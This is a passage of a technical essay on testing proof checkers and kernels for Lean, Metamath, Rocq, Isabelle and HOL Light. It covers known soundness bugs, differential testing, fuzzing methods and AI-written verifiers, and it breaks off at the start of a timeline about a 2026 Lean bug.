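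The corner cases offer a rough way to detect shared code, because a checker's author has some freedom there. The official kernel gives a verdict on 28 of the 30. A comparison of the Arena's results gives these figures:

| Checker | Origin | Verdicts that differ from the official kernel's |
|---|---|---|
| ind-models | Unclear | 0 of 28 |
| lean4lean | Port of the official kernel | 3 of 28 |
| kiota | Written from scratch | 3 of 28 |
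| nanoda | Separate implementation | 5 of 28 |
| con-leche | Verified checker | 10 of 28 |

ind-models also times out on the same two corner cases as the official kernel. On `proj-applied-struct`, it takes the same 14 seconds, although the fastest checker needs about a millisecond. It may have its own approach to inductive types, as the name suggests, but it probably reuses or closely imitates the official kernel's code for definitional equality. Two checkers that match each other are also suspicious. nanobruijn gives the same result as nanoda in all 30 corner cases, and con-leche agrees completely with three other checkers whose names start with "con-".

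Counting differences from the official kernel is a crude way to judge whether a checker is independent. Although kiota is a new implementation and lean4lean is a port, kiota has no more differences than lean4lean, perhaps because developers of new checkers adjust them until they match the official kernel. A low count therefore doesn't prove copying, but a high count is better evidence of independence, since a copy would be unlikely to differ in ten places.

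Translating a checker can introduce bugs. The C# version of tenet gives the right verdict on every test, but the Java version fails on the binary logarithm.

### What lean4lean adds despite its origin

lean4lean is a weak second opinion, but it has other uses. Carneiro wanted a "whitebox" kernel, one whose internal state Lean users can query to see how Lean reduces and type-checks a term. This helps when two checkers disagree. A developer can follow lean4lean step by step to the point where it accepts or rejects the disputed declaration, then look for the corresponding code in C++, which should have nearly the same structure.

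Because lean4lean is written in Lean, Carneiro can also prove theorems about it. He is formalising Lean's type theory and proving that the checker follows it. If he copied a mistake from the official kernel's C++ code, tests that compare the two programs would not find it, but the proof should fail when it reaches that part of the checker. Until then, there is no more reason to trust the unverified parts than the C++ code they came from.

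For someone who just wants to double-check a proof, nanoda is therefore better than lean4lean as a second checker alongside the official kernel. The proof-checking tool Comparator can run both nanoda and the official kernel. But according to Reservoir's *Comparator*, nanoda is optional and the user must compile it separately, so a proof that has passed Comparator may have been checked only by the official kernel.

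## Comparing Metamath verifiers

Unlike Lean's logic, Metamath has a complete written specification, about four pages long. Even so, several Metamath verifiers have accepted invalid proofs.

### The full check

Here is a small Metamath database with one axiom of logic and one attempted proof:

```
$c |- wff setvar ( ) -> = A. $.
$v ph x y $.
wph $f wff ph $.
vx  $f setvar x $.
vy  $f setvar y $.
weq $a wff x = y $.
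${
  $d ph x $.
  ax-5 $a |- ( ph -> A. x ph ) $.
$}
bad $p |- ( x = y -> A. x x = y ) $= vx vy weq vx ax-5 $.
```

The first two lines declare the constants and the variables. Each `$f` line gives a variable its type, so `ph` stands for a formula (`wff` is short for "well-formed formula") and `x` and `y` stand for variables that range over sets. An `$a` line is an axiom. Metamath also uses axioms for grammar. For example, `weq` states only that `x = y` is a formula. The symbol `|-` marks a statement as provable, and `A.` means "for all".

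Metamath's main library includes the axiom `ax-5`, which allows anyone to put "for all x" in front of a formula in which `x` does not occur (Metamath Proof Explorer, *Axiom ax-5*). The line `$d ph x` states that condition.

The last line is a theorem, with its proof after `$=`. If a label in the proof names a hypothesis of the theorem being proved, the verifier puts that hypothesis on its stack. If the label names an axiom or an earlier theorem, the verifier replaces the stack entries for that statement's hypotheses with its conclusion. The entries for the `$f` hypotheses are what replaces each variable, so the verifier doesn't have to search for a substitution, but it must check that the types agree.

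After each label of the proof above, the stack looks like this:

```
vx      setvar x
vy      setvar x,  setvar y
weq     wff x = y
vx      wff x = y,  setvar x
ax-5    |- ( x = y -> A. x x = y )
```

In the last step, `x = y` replaces `ph`, and `x` stays unchanged. One statement remains, and it is exactly the theorem to be proved.

But the theorem is false in any domain with two elements. If the elements are 0 and 1, and `x` and `y` are both 0, then `x = y` is true but "for all x, x = y" is false, because `x` could also be 1.

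### Two disjointness conditions

Only the `$d` line stops this proof. The Metamath book, by Norman Megill and David A. Wheeler, gives two conditions for each pair of variables that an axiom or theorem requires to be disjoint:

1. The two expressions that replace them must have no variable in common.
2. Every pair of variables, one from each expression, must be declared disjoint in the theorem being proved.

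The bad proof breaks the first condition, because `x = y` and `x` both contain `x`.

The second condition is easier to overlook. Suppose the proof replaces the `x` in `ax-5` with a third variable, `z`, to get "if x = y, then for all z, x = y". The expressions `x = y` and `z` share no variables, so the first condition holds. The result is a real theorem, `ax5eq`, but Metamath Proof Explorer's *Theorem ax5eq* lists `z` as disjoint from both `x` and `y`. If a verifier accepted the theorem without those restrictions, a later proof could replace `z` with `x` without breaking any restriction and reach the false statement.

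This gives five small tests of whether a verifier applies `ax-5` correctly:

| `ph` becomes | `x` becomes | Declared disjoint in the theorem | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| `x = y` | `x` | Nothing | Reject |
| `x = y` | `z` | Nothing | Reject |
| `x = y` | `z` | `x` and `z` only | Reject |
| `x = y` | `z` | `x` and `z`, `y` and `z` | Accept |
| A formula with no variables | `x` | Nothing | Accept |

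A verifier that skips the disjointness check altogether fails the first three tests. One that omits only the second condition fails the second and third.

Comparing verifiers' verdicts on the theorem itself is a much quicker way to find such a bug than looking for a proof of False. In 2005 Megill, who created Metamath, discussed on its website a similar theorem without its restriction. He pointed out that the rules of logic alone cannot turn it into a contradiction, because it is true in a domain with one element. Deriving a contradiction requires further axioms, such as those of set theory, that imply at least two different objects exist.

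People also misread the rule as stricter than it is. In *Verifying Disjoint Variable Restrictions*, Frechette (2020) asked why two proofs in the main library seemed to break it. Mario Carneiro answered that each step must satisfy the restrictions of the axiom or theorem it uses. Frechette had applied the restrictions of the theorem being proved, which happened to use the same variable names. A verifier with this mistake would reject valid proofs, and its author would notice as soon as it ran on the library.

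### Many verifiers and one large library

Metamath is well suited to differential testing. Every verifier reads the same text file, so no exporter is needed. There is no definitional equality to decide, so nearly every input has a definite correct verdict that a person can work out from the specification. The Metamath home page counts over a dozen verifiers and names five that routinely check the main library, `set.mm`, which has over 40,000 proofs:

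| Verifier | Language |
|---|---|
| metamath-exe, the original program | C |
| mmj2 | Java |
| smetamath-rs | Rust |
| checkmm | C++ |
| mmverify.py | Python |

People keep writing new Metamath verifiers because the programs are short. The original mmverify.py had about 300 lines. In *New verifiers/parsers/community projects*, Arnoux (2022) listed several that were in progress and worried that the effort was fragmented. More verifiers give a tester more programs to compare, but they also leave fewer people to read each one closely.

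According to the Metamath home page, the verifiers are unlikely to all have the same kind of bug. This is reasonable for five programs in five languages, but some verifiers have a developer in common. Carneiro has worked on mmj2, metamath-knife (a newer verifier written in Rust) and mm-lean4 (written in Lean). If he misunderstood a rule, all three could contain the same mistake.

Accepting Metamath's main library, `set.mm`, is weak evidence that a verifier is sound, because the library, like Mathlib, contains only valid proofs. In *Metamath verifier in Lean 4*, Carneiro (2021) announced that his verifier, mm-lean4, could process `set.mm` in 10 to 12 seconds. Two days later he reported that the first version had not checked the disjointness conditions correctly. The corrected version took about 17 seconds because the missing work belonged in the most heavily used part of the code, so a surprisingly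 fast verifier may be skipping a check.

Testers can still use the library to make invalid inputs. Megill suggested in Frechette's thread that a good way to understand the `$d` rule is to delete one restriction from `set.mm` and read the error message. A program could do this for each theorem in turn and run several verifiers on each result. If they all accept, the theorem probably didn't need the restriction. If only one accepts, it very likely has a soundness bug.

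This only works for restrictions on theorems. If the program deletes a restriction from an axiom, the verifiers should accept the file even if the new axiom leads to a contradiction, because Metamath cannot check whether axioms are true.

Speed is less of a problem for Metamath than for Lean. In 2021 metamath-exe checked all of `set.mm` in 9.8 seconds on Carneiro's computer, so one process could test about 8,800 altered copies of the library in a day. Databases as small as the one above take almost no time to check.

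### A shared collection of bad proofs

Someone writing a new verifier needs invalid proofs from the start. In *Negative use cases database?*, a post to the Metamath mailing list, Samuel Goto (2023) wrote that he kept missing details of the disjointness rule while writing a verifier. Each time, his program accepted a proof it should have rejected, so he got no error message and had to find the mistake by hand. He asked whether anyone had a list of proofs that a verifier must reject.

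Carneiro knew of only two test collections, the one for metamath-exe and Wheeler's metamath-test. The disjointness rule, the only one that blocks the false theorem above, had few tests. Jim Kingdon, who had written three for metamath-exe, replied that he had expected to need many more but wasn't sure what to add. Another developer offered four from his own project, one of them a valid proof.

Wheeler designed metamath-test to run on any verifier, so it can reveal disagreements between verifiers, which tests run on only one program cannot. Tests written for a single program can be more thorough in some respects, such as checking the wording of error messages, and Kingdon considered those of metamath-exe and metamath-knife better developed.

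In September 2025 an AI-written verifier showed how much the general suite left out. Goertzel (2025), in *Codex wrote an MM verifier in Go pretty easily [AI Progress Report]*, had used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to write a verifier in the programming language Go. The agent needed about 40 to 60 minutes, and the result seemed to pass metamath-test. Matthew House, a member of the mailing list, then read the code and listed 19 omissions. Most concerned reading the file, such as not checking that labels are unique or that a symbol is declared only once. At least three could let false proofs through:

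- The verifier did not stop a proof from citing the theorem it was supposed to prove.
- It allowed a proof to use hypotheses that belonged to other theorems.
- It did not check that types matched when it replaced variables.

The next day House ran one of his test files on mmverify.py and found that it also let proofs use other theorems' hypotheses. Zarathustra Goertzel had started the agent in a repository that contained mmverify.py, so the fault in the Go program may well have come from there. Comparing only these two verifiers would not have exposed the fault, even though they are written in different languages and one of them was new. Goertzel then gave House's list to the language model GPT-5, which found four more kinds of input that mmverify.py handled wrongly.

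Goertzel concluded that the agents were good at fixing errors that a test reported but poor at working from a specification. He therefore had agents write a test for each claim in the specification. *AI-written Metamath verifier take II* (Goertzel, 2026) reports that this added about 70 tests to metamath-test, most of them AI-generated, and that filling the gaps in a verifier was relatively easy once the tests existed.

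Testing each claim in the specification is a sensible way to find missing checks in the file reader. However, a model that writes both the test and the verifier may misread a sentence the same way in both. The suite will also tend to miss faults unrelated to any sentence in the specification.

### An overflow in the original verifier

House had found such a fault two months earlier. In *A curious bug in metamath-exe verification*, House (2025) reported that the C program did not check for integer overflow, which occurs when a number is too large for the memory reserved for it. As a result, metamath-exe would validate a false proof on some systems. House built a file that "proved" an arbitrary formula, and metamath-exe reported that all the file's proofs were correct. The file contained no axioms, so the logic could not have caused the error. He had tested the file on one 64-bit Linux machine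 and expected it to work on similar ones.

The other verifiers handled the same situation differently:

| Verifier | Language | Effect of an oversized number |
|---|---|---|
| metamath-exe | C | Can validate a false proof on some systems |
| mmj2 | Java | At worst misreads a step as incomplete or ends the proof early |
| metamath-knife | Rust | Checks for overflow explicitly |
| mmverify.py | Python | None, because integers in Python do not overflow |

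The verifiers in the first two rows both lacked a check, but only the one written in C could be made to validate a false proof. A C program that reads an array with an out-of-range index may continue with whatever value is there, while Java stops the program with an error. This difference in memory safety probably explains much of the result, though the two verifiers also differ in other ways.

Metamath's small logic gives a verifier few rules to get wrong, but the verifier can still have bugs that come from its programming language. For example, Metamath's specification sets no limit on the length of a proof, but metamath-exe is written in C, where integers have a fixed size and the programmer has to check that each value fits. Someone comparing metamath-exe with the specification line by line could easily overlook a missing check.

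No ordinary proof would trigger the overflow, and a test suite based on the specification could easily omit a test for it. Byte-level fuzzing with a tool that detects invalid memory accesses would be a good way to look for similar faults. Comparing builds of the same program for different systems also makes sense. In *BUG #1501 Metamath* (2025), a mailing-list thread, a user reported that metamath-exe kept failing one of its own internal checks. Kingdon tentatively traced this to the difference between 32-bit and 64-bit compilation. The fault was in the code that prints text, so it did not affect any proof.

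### Where verifiers may read the specification differently

The Metamath specification is only four pages long, but metamath-exe and metamath-knife interpret it differently, so Goertzel's team gave its new verifier a separate mode to match each. Goertzel writes that the two "differ conservatively", presumably meaning that neither interpretation lets a false theorem through, but he does not list the differences.

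The Metamath book itself leaves several points to the verifier:

- **Included files.** One database file can include another. The book does not specify whether the path starts from the directory where the program is running or from the one that contains the file.
- **Repeated inclusion.** A verifier must ignore the second inclusion of a file, but it may treat two spellings of the same file name as different files.
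- **Incomplete proofs.** A question mark in a proof stands for a missing step. A verifier may skip the proof, though it should warn the user.

If one verifier skips an incomplete proof with a warning and another reports an error, neither has a soundness bug. A tester should therefore record "incomplete" as a separate outcome, much as the Lean Kernel Arena separates a decline from a rejection.

Some verifiers are stricter or more lenient than the specification. The header of mmverify.py, in a copy published as *raph leviens mmverify metamath python proof checker* (Levien, 2019), mentions a rule that type hypotheses must not come after logical ones. The specification has no such rule, so the program may reject a valid database. Since June 2006, the specification has forbidden labels that match a mathematical symbol, solely to make some parsers easier to write. An older verifier might still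 accept such labels.

The treatment of dummy variables, which appear in a proof but not in the theorem it proves, is more contentious. The specification requires authors to declare them disjoint where the proof depends on it. Carneiro pointed out that a verifier could safely assume they are disjoint, because later uses of the theorem never replace them. In *How to encode first-order logic without equality in Metamath* (2019), Megill defended the requirement because it keeps the language simple and hides no restrictions. A verifier that makes the assumption will accept files that the specification forbids, but no false theorem can result. A tester who compares it with a stricter verifier will see many such disagreements and should filter them out first.

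### A verifier with a correctness proof

Carneiro wrote mm-lean4 in Lean partly so that someone could eventually prove it correct. He began work on the theory in May 2021. The formal definition of provability in Metamath allows a proof to apply only axioms, but every real verifier also lets it apply earlier theorems. Carneiro proved in Lean that applying earlier theorems never makes anything new provable.

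Goertzel announced on 28 May 2026 that Codex and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had completed the work. The main theorems connect each step of the program with the mathematical definition of a valid proof. According to Goertzel, the agents struggled with loops, the parser, and the mismatch between the arrays the program stores data in and the lists the proofs reason about. The verifier checks `set.mm` in about 42 seconds on his machine.

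He calls the verifier "plausibly correct", writes that the main theorems "look probably fine" after he tried to look them over, and apologises in advance in case it turns out to be "yet another dud". Carneiro had pointed out some issues, which the agents fixed, but the announcement does not mention a full review by Carneiro or anyone else. Nobody replied to the announcement on the mailing list in the first ten days.

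Reviewing the result should take much less work than producing it, because Lean's kernel has already checked the proofs. A reviewer mainly has to confirm that the final theorem covers the program people actually run, including the parser, and that the proof uses no extra axioms. The axioms are worth checking because Goertzel mentions that adding "cheap axioms" would have been an easy way around the difficulties with the parser.

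The reviewer also has to compare the Lean definition of provability with the book's. Carneiro's *Models for Metamath* (2016) gives a mathematical version based on the book's appendix, with one small change to how variables get their types. It also proves that Metamath's axioms for set theory have a model, so if a verifier accepted a contradiction from those axioms, the error would almost certainly be in the verifier.

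If the correctness proof passes such a review, mm-lean4 could serve as an oracle for mutated databases. It would give fewer ambiguous rejections than con-leche does for Lean, because Metamath has no definitional equality. Until then, a tester should treat its results like any other verifier's and investigate when they differ from the others'.

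## Testing the kernels of Rocq, Isabelle and the HOL systems

Lean and Metamath each have several complete checkers that read the same file. For Rocq, Isabelle and the HOL systems, a tester usually has to use a checker that shares code with the kernel, covers only part of the logic, or needs a translation first. Some useful comparisons don't need a second checker.

### Rocq's register of critical bugs

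Rocq's public register of critical bugs goes back to version 8.0. A typical entry lists the faulty component, the release that introduced the bug, the affected releases, the fix and who found it. Many also list a test file, an estimate of how likely a user is to trigger the bug by accident, and whether it affected rocqchk (formerly coqchk), Rocq's separate checker.

For example, one of the kernel's evaluators used to confuse constructors in types that had more than 256 of them, which made False provable. The bug dated from version 8.1, and the developers fixed it in 2015. Monniaux and Boulmé (2022) discuss it in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*. A generator that tried types whose number of constructors was just above a power of two would have found it quickly.

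Debian's copy of the register, from version 8.20.0, lists 49 fixed bugs:

| Part of the system | Fixed bugs |
|---|---|
| Evaluators | 19 |
| Universe levels | 7 |
| Basic typing rules | 6 |
| Conflicts with axioms in the library | 6 |
| Modules | 5 |
| Primitive projections | 3 |
| Other | 3 |

Five of the bugs, spread over three of these headings, concern the guard checker. Machine integers, floating-point numbers and built-in arrays also cause bugs in several places. In the forum thread *How can Coq accept an unsound proof if the kernel is correct?*, one participant blames these primitive types for most of the bugs in the two fast evaluators, but in the register they account for about half.

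Monniaux and Boulmé quote an estimate that people have found about one critical bug a year in Coq. The 49 fixes from October 2004 to 2024 average about two and a half a year. If bugs in the evaluators and conflicts with library axioms don't count as kernel bugs, 24 remain, or a little over one a year.

The rate has been higher recently. Version 9.1 fixed three guard-checker bugs, and Rocq (2025) lists these fixes first among that release's main changes. Version 9.2.0 fixed at least two more bugs, NVD's *CVE-2026-72703* and Red Hat's (2026) CVE-2026-72705, and version 9.3.0 fixed the universe setting that outlasted its module. That makes at least six in about a year, but some came from Stérin's search with Claude, so the rate may be higher only because people searched harder.

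### Comparing Rocq's three evaluators

Checking a Rocq proof can require a lot of computation, and the kernel has three ways to evaluate terms. The standard evaluator works on terms directly and is slow. The second compiles terms to bytecode and runs them on a virtual machine. The third translates them into OCaml, the language Rocq is written in, and compiles the result to machine code. All three should give the same answer, so a tester can generate a term, evaluate it all three ways and look for differences.

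The 19 evaluator bugs in the register suggest that this would work well:

| Evaluators affected | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Standard only | 2 |
| Bytecode only | 10 |
| Native only | 3 |
| Bytecode and native | 2 |
| All three | 2 |

In principle, the right input would expose 17 of the 19 bugs as a disagreement. One of the bytecode bugs gave wrong results when shifting an integer's bits by a large amount. It was present from version 8.10 to 8.19, and according to the register, someone could have exploited it by chance. Testing with random integers and shift sizes would probably have exposed it within seconds.

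Other bugs need less obvious inputs. The native evaluator once translated two different Rocq names into the same OCaml name, which made it possible to identify True with False. A fuzzer that names everything `x1`, `x2` and so on would never trigger this bug. Several memory errors appear only with very large terms, and at least one bug requires a tactic that tampers with the evaluator's stored values.

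The two bugs in all three evaluators are common-mode failures. One gave wrong results when multiplying large integers on 32-bit machines, so comparing 32-bit and 64-bit builds would have revealed it. In the other, the kernel failed to undo a modification to built-in arrays before comparing them. A tester could look for similar faults by writing the same program with arrays and with ordinary lists, then comparing the results.

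According to Rocq's release notes, version 9.2.0 restored the native evaluator for the current generation of OCaml, but only on some x86 machines.

### What rocqchk repeats

rocqchk reads compiled library files and type-checks their contents again in a separate process. It runs no tactics and loads no plugins. It also lacks the two fast evaluators, so it repeats their computations with the standard one. Running rocqchk on a development is therefore already a form of evaluator comparison. Monniaux and Boulmé mention that it can also list any safety checks that the author of a development switched off.

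The separate process is useful because Rocq's kernel shares memory with untrusted parts of the system. A memory error in the elaborator could in principle corrupt the kernel's data, and the kernel would then give a wrong verdict even if its own code were correct.

Of the 49 fixed bugs, the register lists 23 as not affecting rocqchk and 10 as affecting it. For the other 16, the developers left the field blank or were unsure. Eighteen of the 23 didn't affect rocqchk simply because it lacks the components they were in. It offers much less protection against bugs in code that the two programs share. At least four bugs introduced since version 8.10 affected exactly the same releases of both programs, including one that simplified a universe level two steps above the lowest to one step above it.

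This makes rocqchk roughly comparable to lean4lean as a second check. When rocqchk agrees with the kernel, that is good evidence against a fault in a fast evaluator or a plugin, but weak evidence that the typing rules are right.

Even so, rocqchk has found a kernel bug. Enrico Tassi ran it on Mathematical Components, a large algebra library, and found that Rocq was not saving certain universe constraints in compiled files. Rocq's developers fixed this in March 2014. The bug would have shown up even if every proof in the library was valid, because the compiled files were missing information.

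rocqchk has bugs of its own too. Mario Carneiro found that it did not properly check the data it read from compiled files, so a specially crafted file could crash it or make it run arbitrary code. Version 8.19 fixed this.

### A verified checker for part of Rocq

Rocq's verified type checker comes from the MetaRocq project (formerly MetaCoq), which has formalised Rocq's type theory in Rocq itself. Monniaux and Boulmé describe the checker as covering a significant subset of the kernel. It leaves out the bytecode and native evaluators, the module system's functors, and the guard checker, which its proof takes for granted.

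In the register, only 16 of the 49 fixed bugs are in the groups that a checker for the core type theory could cover, namely basic typing, universe levels and primitive projections. Four of the 16 concern the guard checker, so a core type theory checker could cover at most 12.

For those parts, the verified checker could make a good oracle. MetaRocq has a command, `SafeCheck`, that runs it on a Rocq term. A tester could proceed as follows:

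1. Take a small valid term and mutate it, for example by changing a universe level or a branch of a case distinction.
2. Discard any mutant that uses a feature MetaRocq does not support, and record it as a decline.
3. Submit the rest to both checkers.
4. Examine every mutant that the kernel accepts and the verified checker rejects.

Termination checking needs separate tests. Tan and Forster have written a faithful copy of Rocq's guard checker in Rocq. Comparing the copy with the original would reveal few faults, since both should have the same ones, but trying to prove the copy correct could expose them.

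A hole in the kernel can also affect a verification project. MetaRocq's release notes for *v1.4 9.0.1* list a fix to a proof that had used a hole in Rocq's guard checker. MetaRocq's developers presumably did not know about the hole, since they replaced the proof after the hole was fixed in Rocq.

Monniaux and Boulmé consider it highly unlikely that the developers of CompCert, a verified C compiler, would accidentally exploit a Rocq bug and so let an incorrect optimisation through. They may well be right, because such a mistake would also have to escape code review and testing. But the MetaRocq case suggests that a proof can depend on a kernel bug without anyone noticing, at least when the theorem is true.

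### Generating calls to a HOL kernel

Isabelle and the HOL systems normally keep no proof terms, so a tester has to generate sequences of kernel calls instead of mutating a proof. The developers of Edinburgh LCF discarded proofs to save scarce memory. They wrote in 1979 that ML's type discipline "releases us from the need to preserve whole proofs" (quoted in Paulson, 2012, *LCF + Logical Frameworks = Isabelle*).

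HOL Light's kernel is a good first target because it has only 676 lines and ten rules. A fuzzer for it could work like this:

1. Start with a stock of small types and terms, and an empty stock of theorems.
2. Choose a kernel function and call it with arguments from the stock.
3. If the call fails, discard it. If it returns a theorem, add the theorem to the stock.
4. Check whether the new theorem is actually true, and repeat.

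Most random calls will fail. The rule for chaining equalities, for instance, needs one theorem of the form `a = b` and another of the form `b = c`, with the same `b`. The fuzzer should therefore choose the first theorem at random and then look for a second one that fits.

The last step needs an oracle, and HOL Light's ten rules allow a fairly simple one. The rules are valid for nonempty types of any size, so any theorem that follows from them alone must be true even if each type variable stands for a set with one or two elements. With sets this small, the tester can check a theorem by trying every possible value of its variables, as in a truth table. If any choice of values makes the hypotheses true and the conclusion false, the kernel has a soundness bug.

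The tables grow quickly. There are two truth values, four functions from truth values to truth values, 16 functions from those four functions to truth values, and 65,536 functions from those 16 to truth values. The method also fails for theorems that depend on HOL Light's axiom of infinity, which is false in every finite model. But many mistakes in substitution or side conditions should appear at the smallest types.

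Replacing a type variable is a good example of where a kernel could go wrong. Consider this theorem, in which `α` can be any type:

```
(λ(x : bool). (x : α)) y = (x : α)
```

It contains two different variables called `x`. The function ignores its argument, a truth value, and returns the outer `x`, which has type `α`. Now suppose the fuzzer asks the kernel to replace `α` with `bool`. The two variables would then have the same name and the same type, so a correct kernel has to rename one of them:

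```
(λ(x' : bool). x) y = x
```

A kernel that forgot to do so would return this instead:

```
(λ(x : bool). x) y = x
```

The function now returns its argument, so the "theorem" becomes `y = x` for any two truth values. This is false when `x` and `y` differ, and it implies "true equals false". A fuzzer that gave every variable a fresh name would never test this case, so it should reuse a few names as often as possible.

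The side conditions on rules should be tested the same way. From `a = b`, HOL Light can conclude that the functions `λx. a` and `λx. b` are equal, but only if no hypothesis mentions `x`. Without that condition, the hypothesis that `x` is true would imply that the identity function equals the function that always returns true. The table row where `x` is true is enough to detect the mistake, because the hypothesis holds there and the conclusion is false.

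Isabelle needs a more elaborate harness. Its "oracles" accept theorems from external tools without a proof, so a tester must exclude oracles from the search. Isabelle also checks proofs in parallel, so one thread may use a lemma that another is still proving, on the promise that a proof will follow. According to an anecdote among Isabelle users, the first parallel version allowed a proof to rely on the same promise it was meant to fulfil. Calling kernel functions one at a time would not expose such a fault. The tester should also take the final verdict from a finished batch build, because Isabelle's editor may continue past a proof that never terminates.

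### Circular definitions in Isabelle

The best-known soundness problem in Isabelle concerned definitions, which a fuzzer that used only inference rules would not test. Isabelle lets users overload a constant by giving it separate definitions at different types, such as zero for numbers and zero for matrices. The system has to make sure that these definitions aren't circular.

Ondřej Kunčar and Andrei Popescu analysed a circle that went through a type. A constant could depend on a new type whose own definition depended on that constant. Isabelle looked for circles among constants but did not follow the dependency through the type definition. Here is the resulting paradox in words. Let `T` be the type that contains "true" and the truth value `c`, and define `c` to mean that `T` has two different elements:

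- If `c` is true, `T` has only one element, so `c` is false.
- If `c` is false, `T` has two elements, so `c` is true.

Later versions of Isabelle reject such definitions. The truth-table oracle could have found the problem if the tester had also checked, after the kernel accepted a definition, whether any value of the new constant satisfies it. A proper definition always has such a value, but here neither of the two possible values works.

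Isabelle's community disagreed about how serious this was. In a mailing-list message, Ken Kubota objected to grouping a flaw in the logical kernel with hacks that the implementation allows. Kubota argued that this more or less gives up the LCF approach. The distinction matters to a tester because such a hack has to get around ML's protection, while the circular definition used an ordinary feature of Isabelle. It seems reasonable to count the circular definition as a soundness bug, whichever module lacked the check.

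Kubota contrasted Isabelle with HOL Zero, a HOL system that offered a reward for soundness-related flaws. A reward gives outsiders a reason to look, and "soundness-related" covers faults that mislead users without giving a proof of False. But the reward also makes HOL Zero's bug count harder to compare with those of other systems, most of which have never paid anyone to search.

### Replaying proofs in another checker

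An HOL system can record its kernel calls in a file for another program to repeat. OpenTheory is a standard format for such recordings. Holide translates OpenTheory files into input for Dedukti, a proof checker that can handle many logics.

In *A Qualitative Analysis of Kernel Extension for Higher Order Proof Checking*, Wang (2024) used Holide to translate the recorded proofs of HOL Light's standard library and Dedukti to check the result. The recorded proofs took up 5.4 MB after compression. Translation took 56 seconds and checking another 31, which is fast enough to repeat after every change to the kernel.

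The recording comes from a modified version of HOL Light, so this tests a slightly different program from the one most users run. The translation can also hide or introduce errors, because someone has to tell Dedukti what the rules of HOL are. Each rule becomes a constant with a type, and Dedukti checks only that every use fits the type. Take the rule that proves a statement for all `x`, here in simplified notation:

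```
right:  (p : A → Prop) → ((x : A) → Proof (p x)) → Proof (forall p)
wrong:  (p : A → Prop) → (x : A) → Proof (p x) → Proof (forall p)
```

The correct version requires a method for proving `p x` for every `x`, but the wrong version omits a pair of parentheses and so requires a proof for only one `x`. Dedukti would then accept a proof that zero equals zero as a proof that every number equals zero. Valid proofs from HOL Light's library might never reveal the mistake, so a tester should also write some invalid recordings by hand and confirm that Dedukti rejects them.

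A translator might also hide a kernel's mistake by correcting it. If HOL Light confused the two variables called `x` in the earlier example and the translator handled them properly, Dedukti would accept a true theorem while HOL Light displayed a false one. The tester therefore has to compare the final statements as well as the verdicts. If an export presents definitions as axioms, a second checker will accept a circular definition like Isabelle's.

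Isabelle can export proof terms, and researchers have built a checker for them and proved it correct in Isabelle. A soundness bug in Isabelle could in theory undermine that correctness proof, but only if the bug affected that particular proof. A checker that takes definitions as given would still miss a circular definition.

*Candle* (2025) describes a more direct comparison for HOL Light. Candle is a clone of HOL Light with a proof, extending down to the machine code, that every fact it exports is valid in higher-order logic. Because Candle closely imitates HOL Light, a fuzzer could send both systems nearly the same sequence of kernel calls without translating proofs. If HOL Light returned a theorem and Candle did not, the bug would most likely be in HOL Light.

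Candle and HOL Light use different dialects of ML, so some scripts will need changes to run on both, and a change might remove the detail that triggers a bug. The fuzzer can easily avoid this for generated tests by producing both versions of each call from the same description. Candle looks like the most promising oracle among the second checkers for LCF-style systems.

### Fewer bugs or fewer people looking

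The Lean bug that Ramana Kumar found in July 2026 produced a false refutation of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem. Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, discussed the bug on his blog, Machine Logic, in a post titled "Why is it all in the kernel?" He wrote that he wasn't gloating and that, for all he knew, someone would discover a "new and monstrous bug" tomorrow, but his question about why so much is in the kernel is a fair one about design.

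Kumar's bug was in the kernel's treatment of nested inductive types. HOL Light's kernel has no inductive types. When a user defines a type of trees, a program outside the kernel constructs it from existing types and proves its induction principle through ordinary kernel calls. If that program makes a mistake, the kernel rejects a step or the user gets a different theorem from the one they wanted. A bug like Kumar's therefore could not lead to a proof of False in HOL Light unless one of the kernel's few primitive functions was also wrong. The same applies to bugs in Rocq's guard checker, which has no counterpart in HOL Light's kernel.

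Small kernels make proofs longer and slower to check. Wang measured this effect by adding two logical symbols and four rules to HOL Light's kernel. Proving "A or B" from A then took 21 recorded steps instead of 156. The files for the standard library shrank by about 36%, and Dedukti checked them in 38% less time. Wang also notes that soundness becomes harder to guarantee as a kernel gains symbols and rules. Lean 4's developers made a similar trade-off between kernel size and efficiency.

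Supporters of LCF-style systems also argue that their small kernels are the reason so few soundness bugs are known despite so much use. People have used Isabelle and HOL Light heavily for decades, and Amazon recently announced about 260,000 lines of Isabelle proofs about the software that isolates its cloud customers from one another.

Sceptics reply that bug counts mostly measure how much attention a system gets. Users find some bugs by doing something unusual, and which ones they find depends on which features are popular. People find other bugs only by reading the code for holes, and few do this for smaller systems. Metamath, whose core is even simpler than HOL Light's, supports the sceptics' case. Its original verifier had successfully checked the main library for years before Matthew House found that an integer overflow could make it accept a false proof.

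Heavy use is weak evidence of soundness, for the same reason as with Mathlib. The 2026 searches with language models did not cover Isabelle or the HOL systems. Reports from 2025 and 2026 of new kernel bugs in those systems are hard to find, as are reports of comparable searches.

The design argument is more convincing than the bug counts, because a kernel without a guard checker can't have a guard-checker bug, however many people look for one. It is still unknown how much safer this makes HOL Light or Isabelle in practice, and Isabelle's larger kernel may benefit less than HOL Light's. A useful next step would be to have a language model search both kernels for bugs for 72 hours, the same time Stérin's agents had, with past bug reports and expert advice of similar quality. HOL Light's kernel is only 676 lines, so a person could go through the model's notes and check them for real bugs dismissed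 as harmless.

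## From a suspicious result to a confirmed soundness bug

When two checkers disagree, or all of them accept an implausible theorem, the tester doesn't yet know whether there is a soundness bug. Finding out usually takes these steps:

1. Reproduce the result on the current version of every checker.
2. Decide from the rules of the logic which checker is wrong.
3. Shrink the input.
4. Find out whether the wrong acceptance yields a proof of False.
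5. Work out who could exploit it.
6. Report it.
7. Fix it and look for similar gaps nearby.
8. Keep the shrunken input as a permanent test.

Lean's users and developers went through all of them in the summer of 2026 with bug 14576, named after its number in Lean's issue tracker.

### A "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. Nobody has proved or refuted it.

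In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof". It contained no `sorry`, the placeholder Lean users write for a missing proof. The official kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old copy of nanoda. On the discussion site Tildes, skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, quotes much of Leonardo de Moura's own account of what followed. Together with Lean's release notes and a security advisory, it gives this timeline:

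| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
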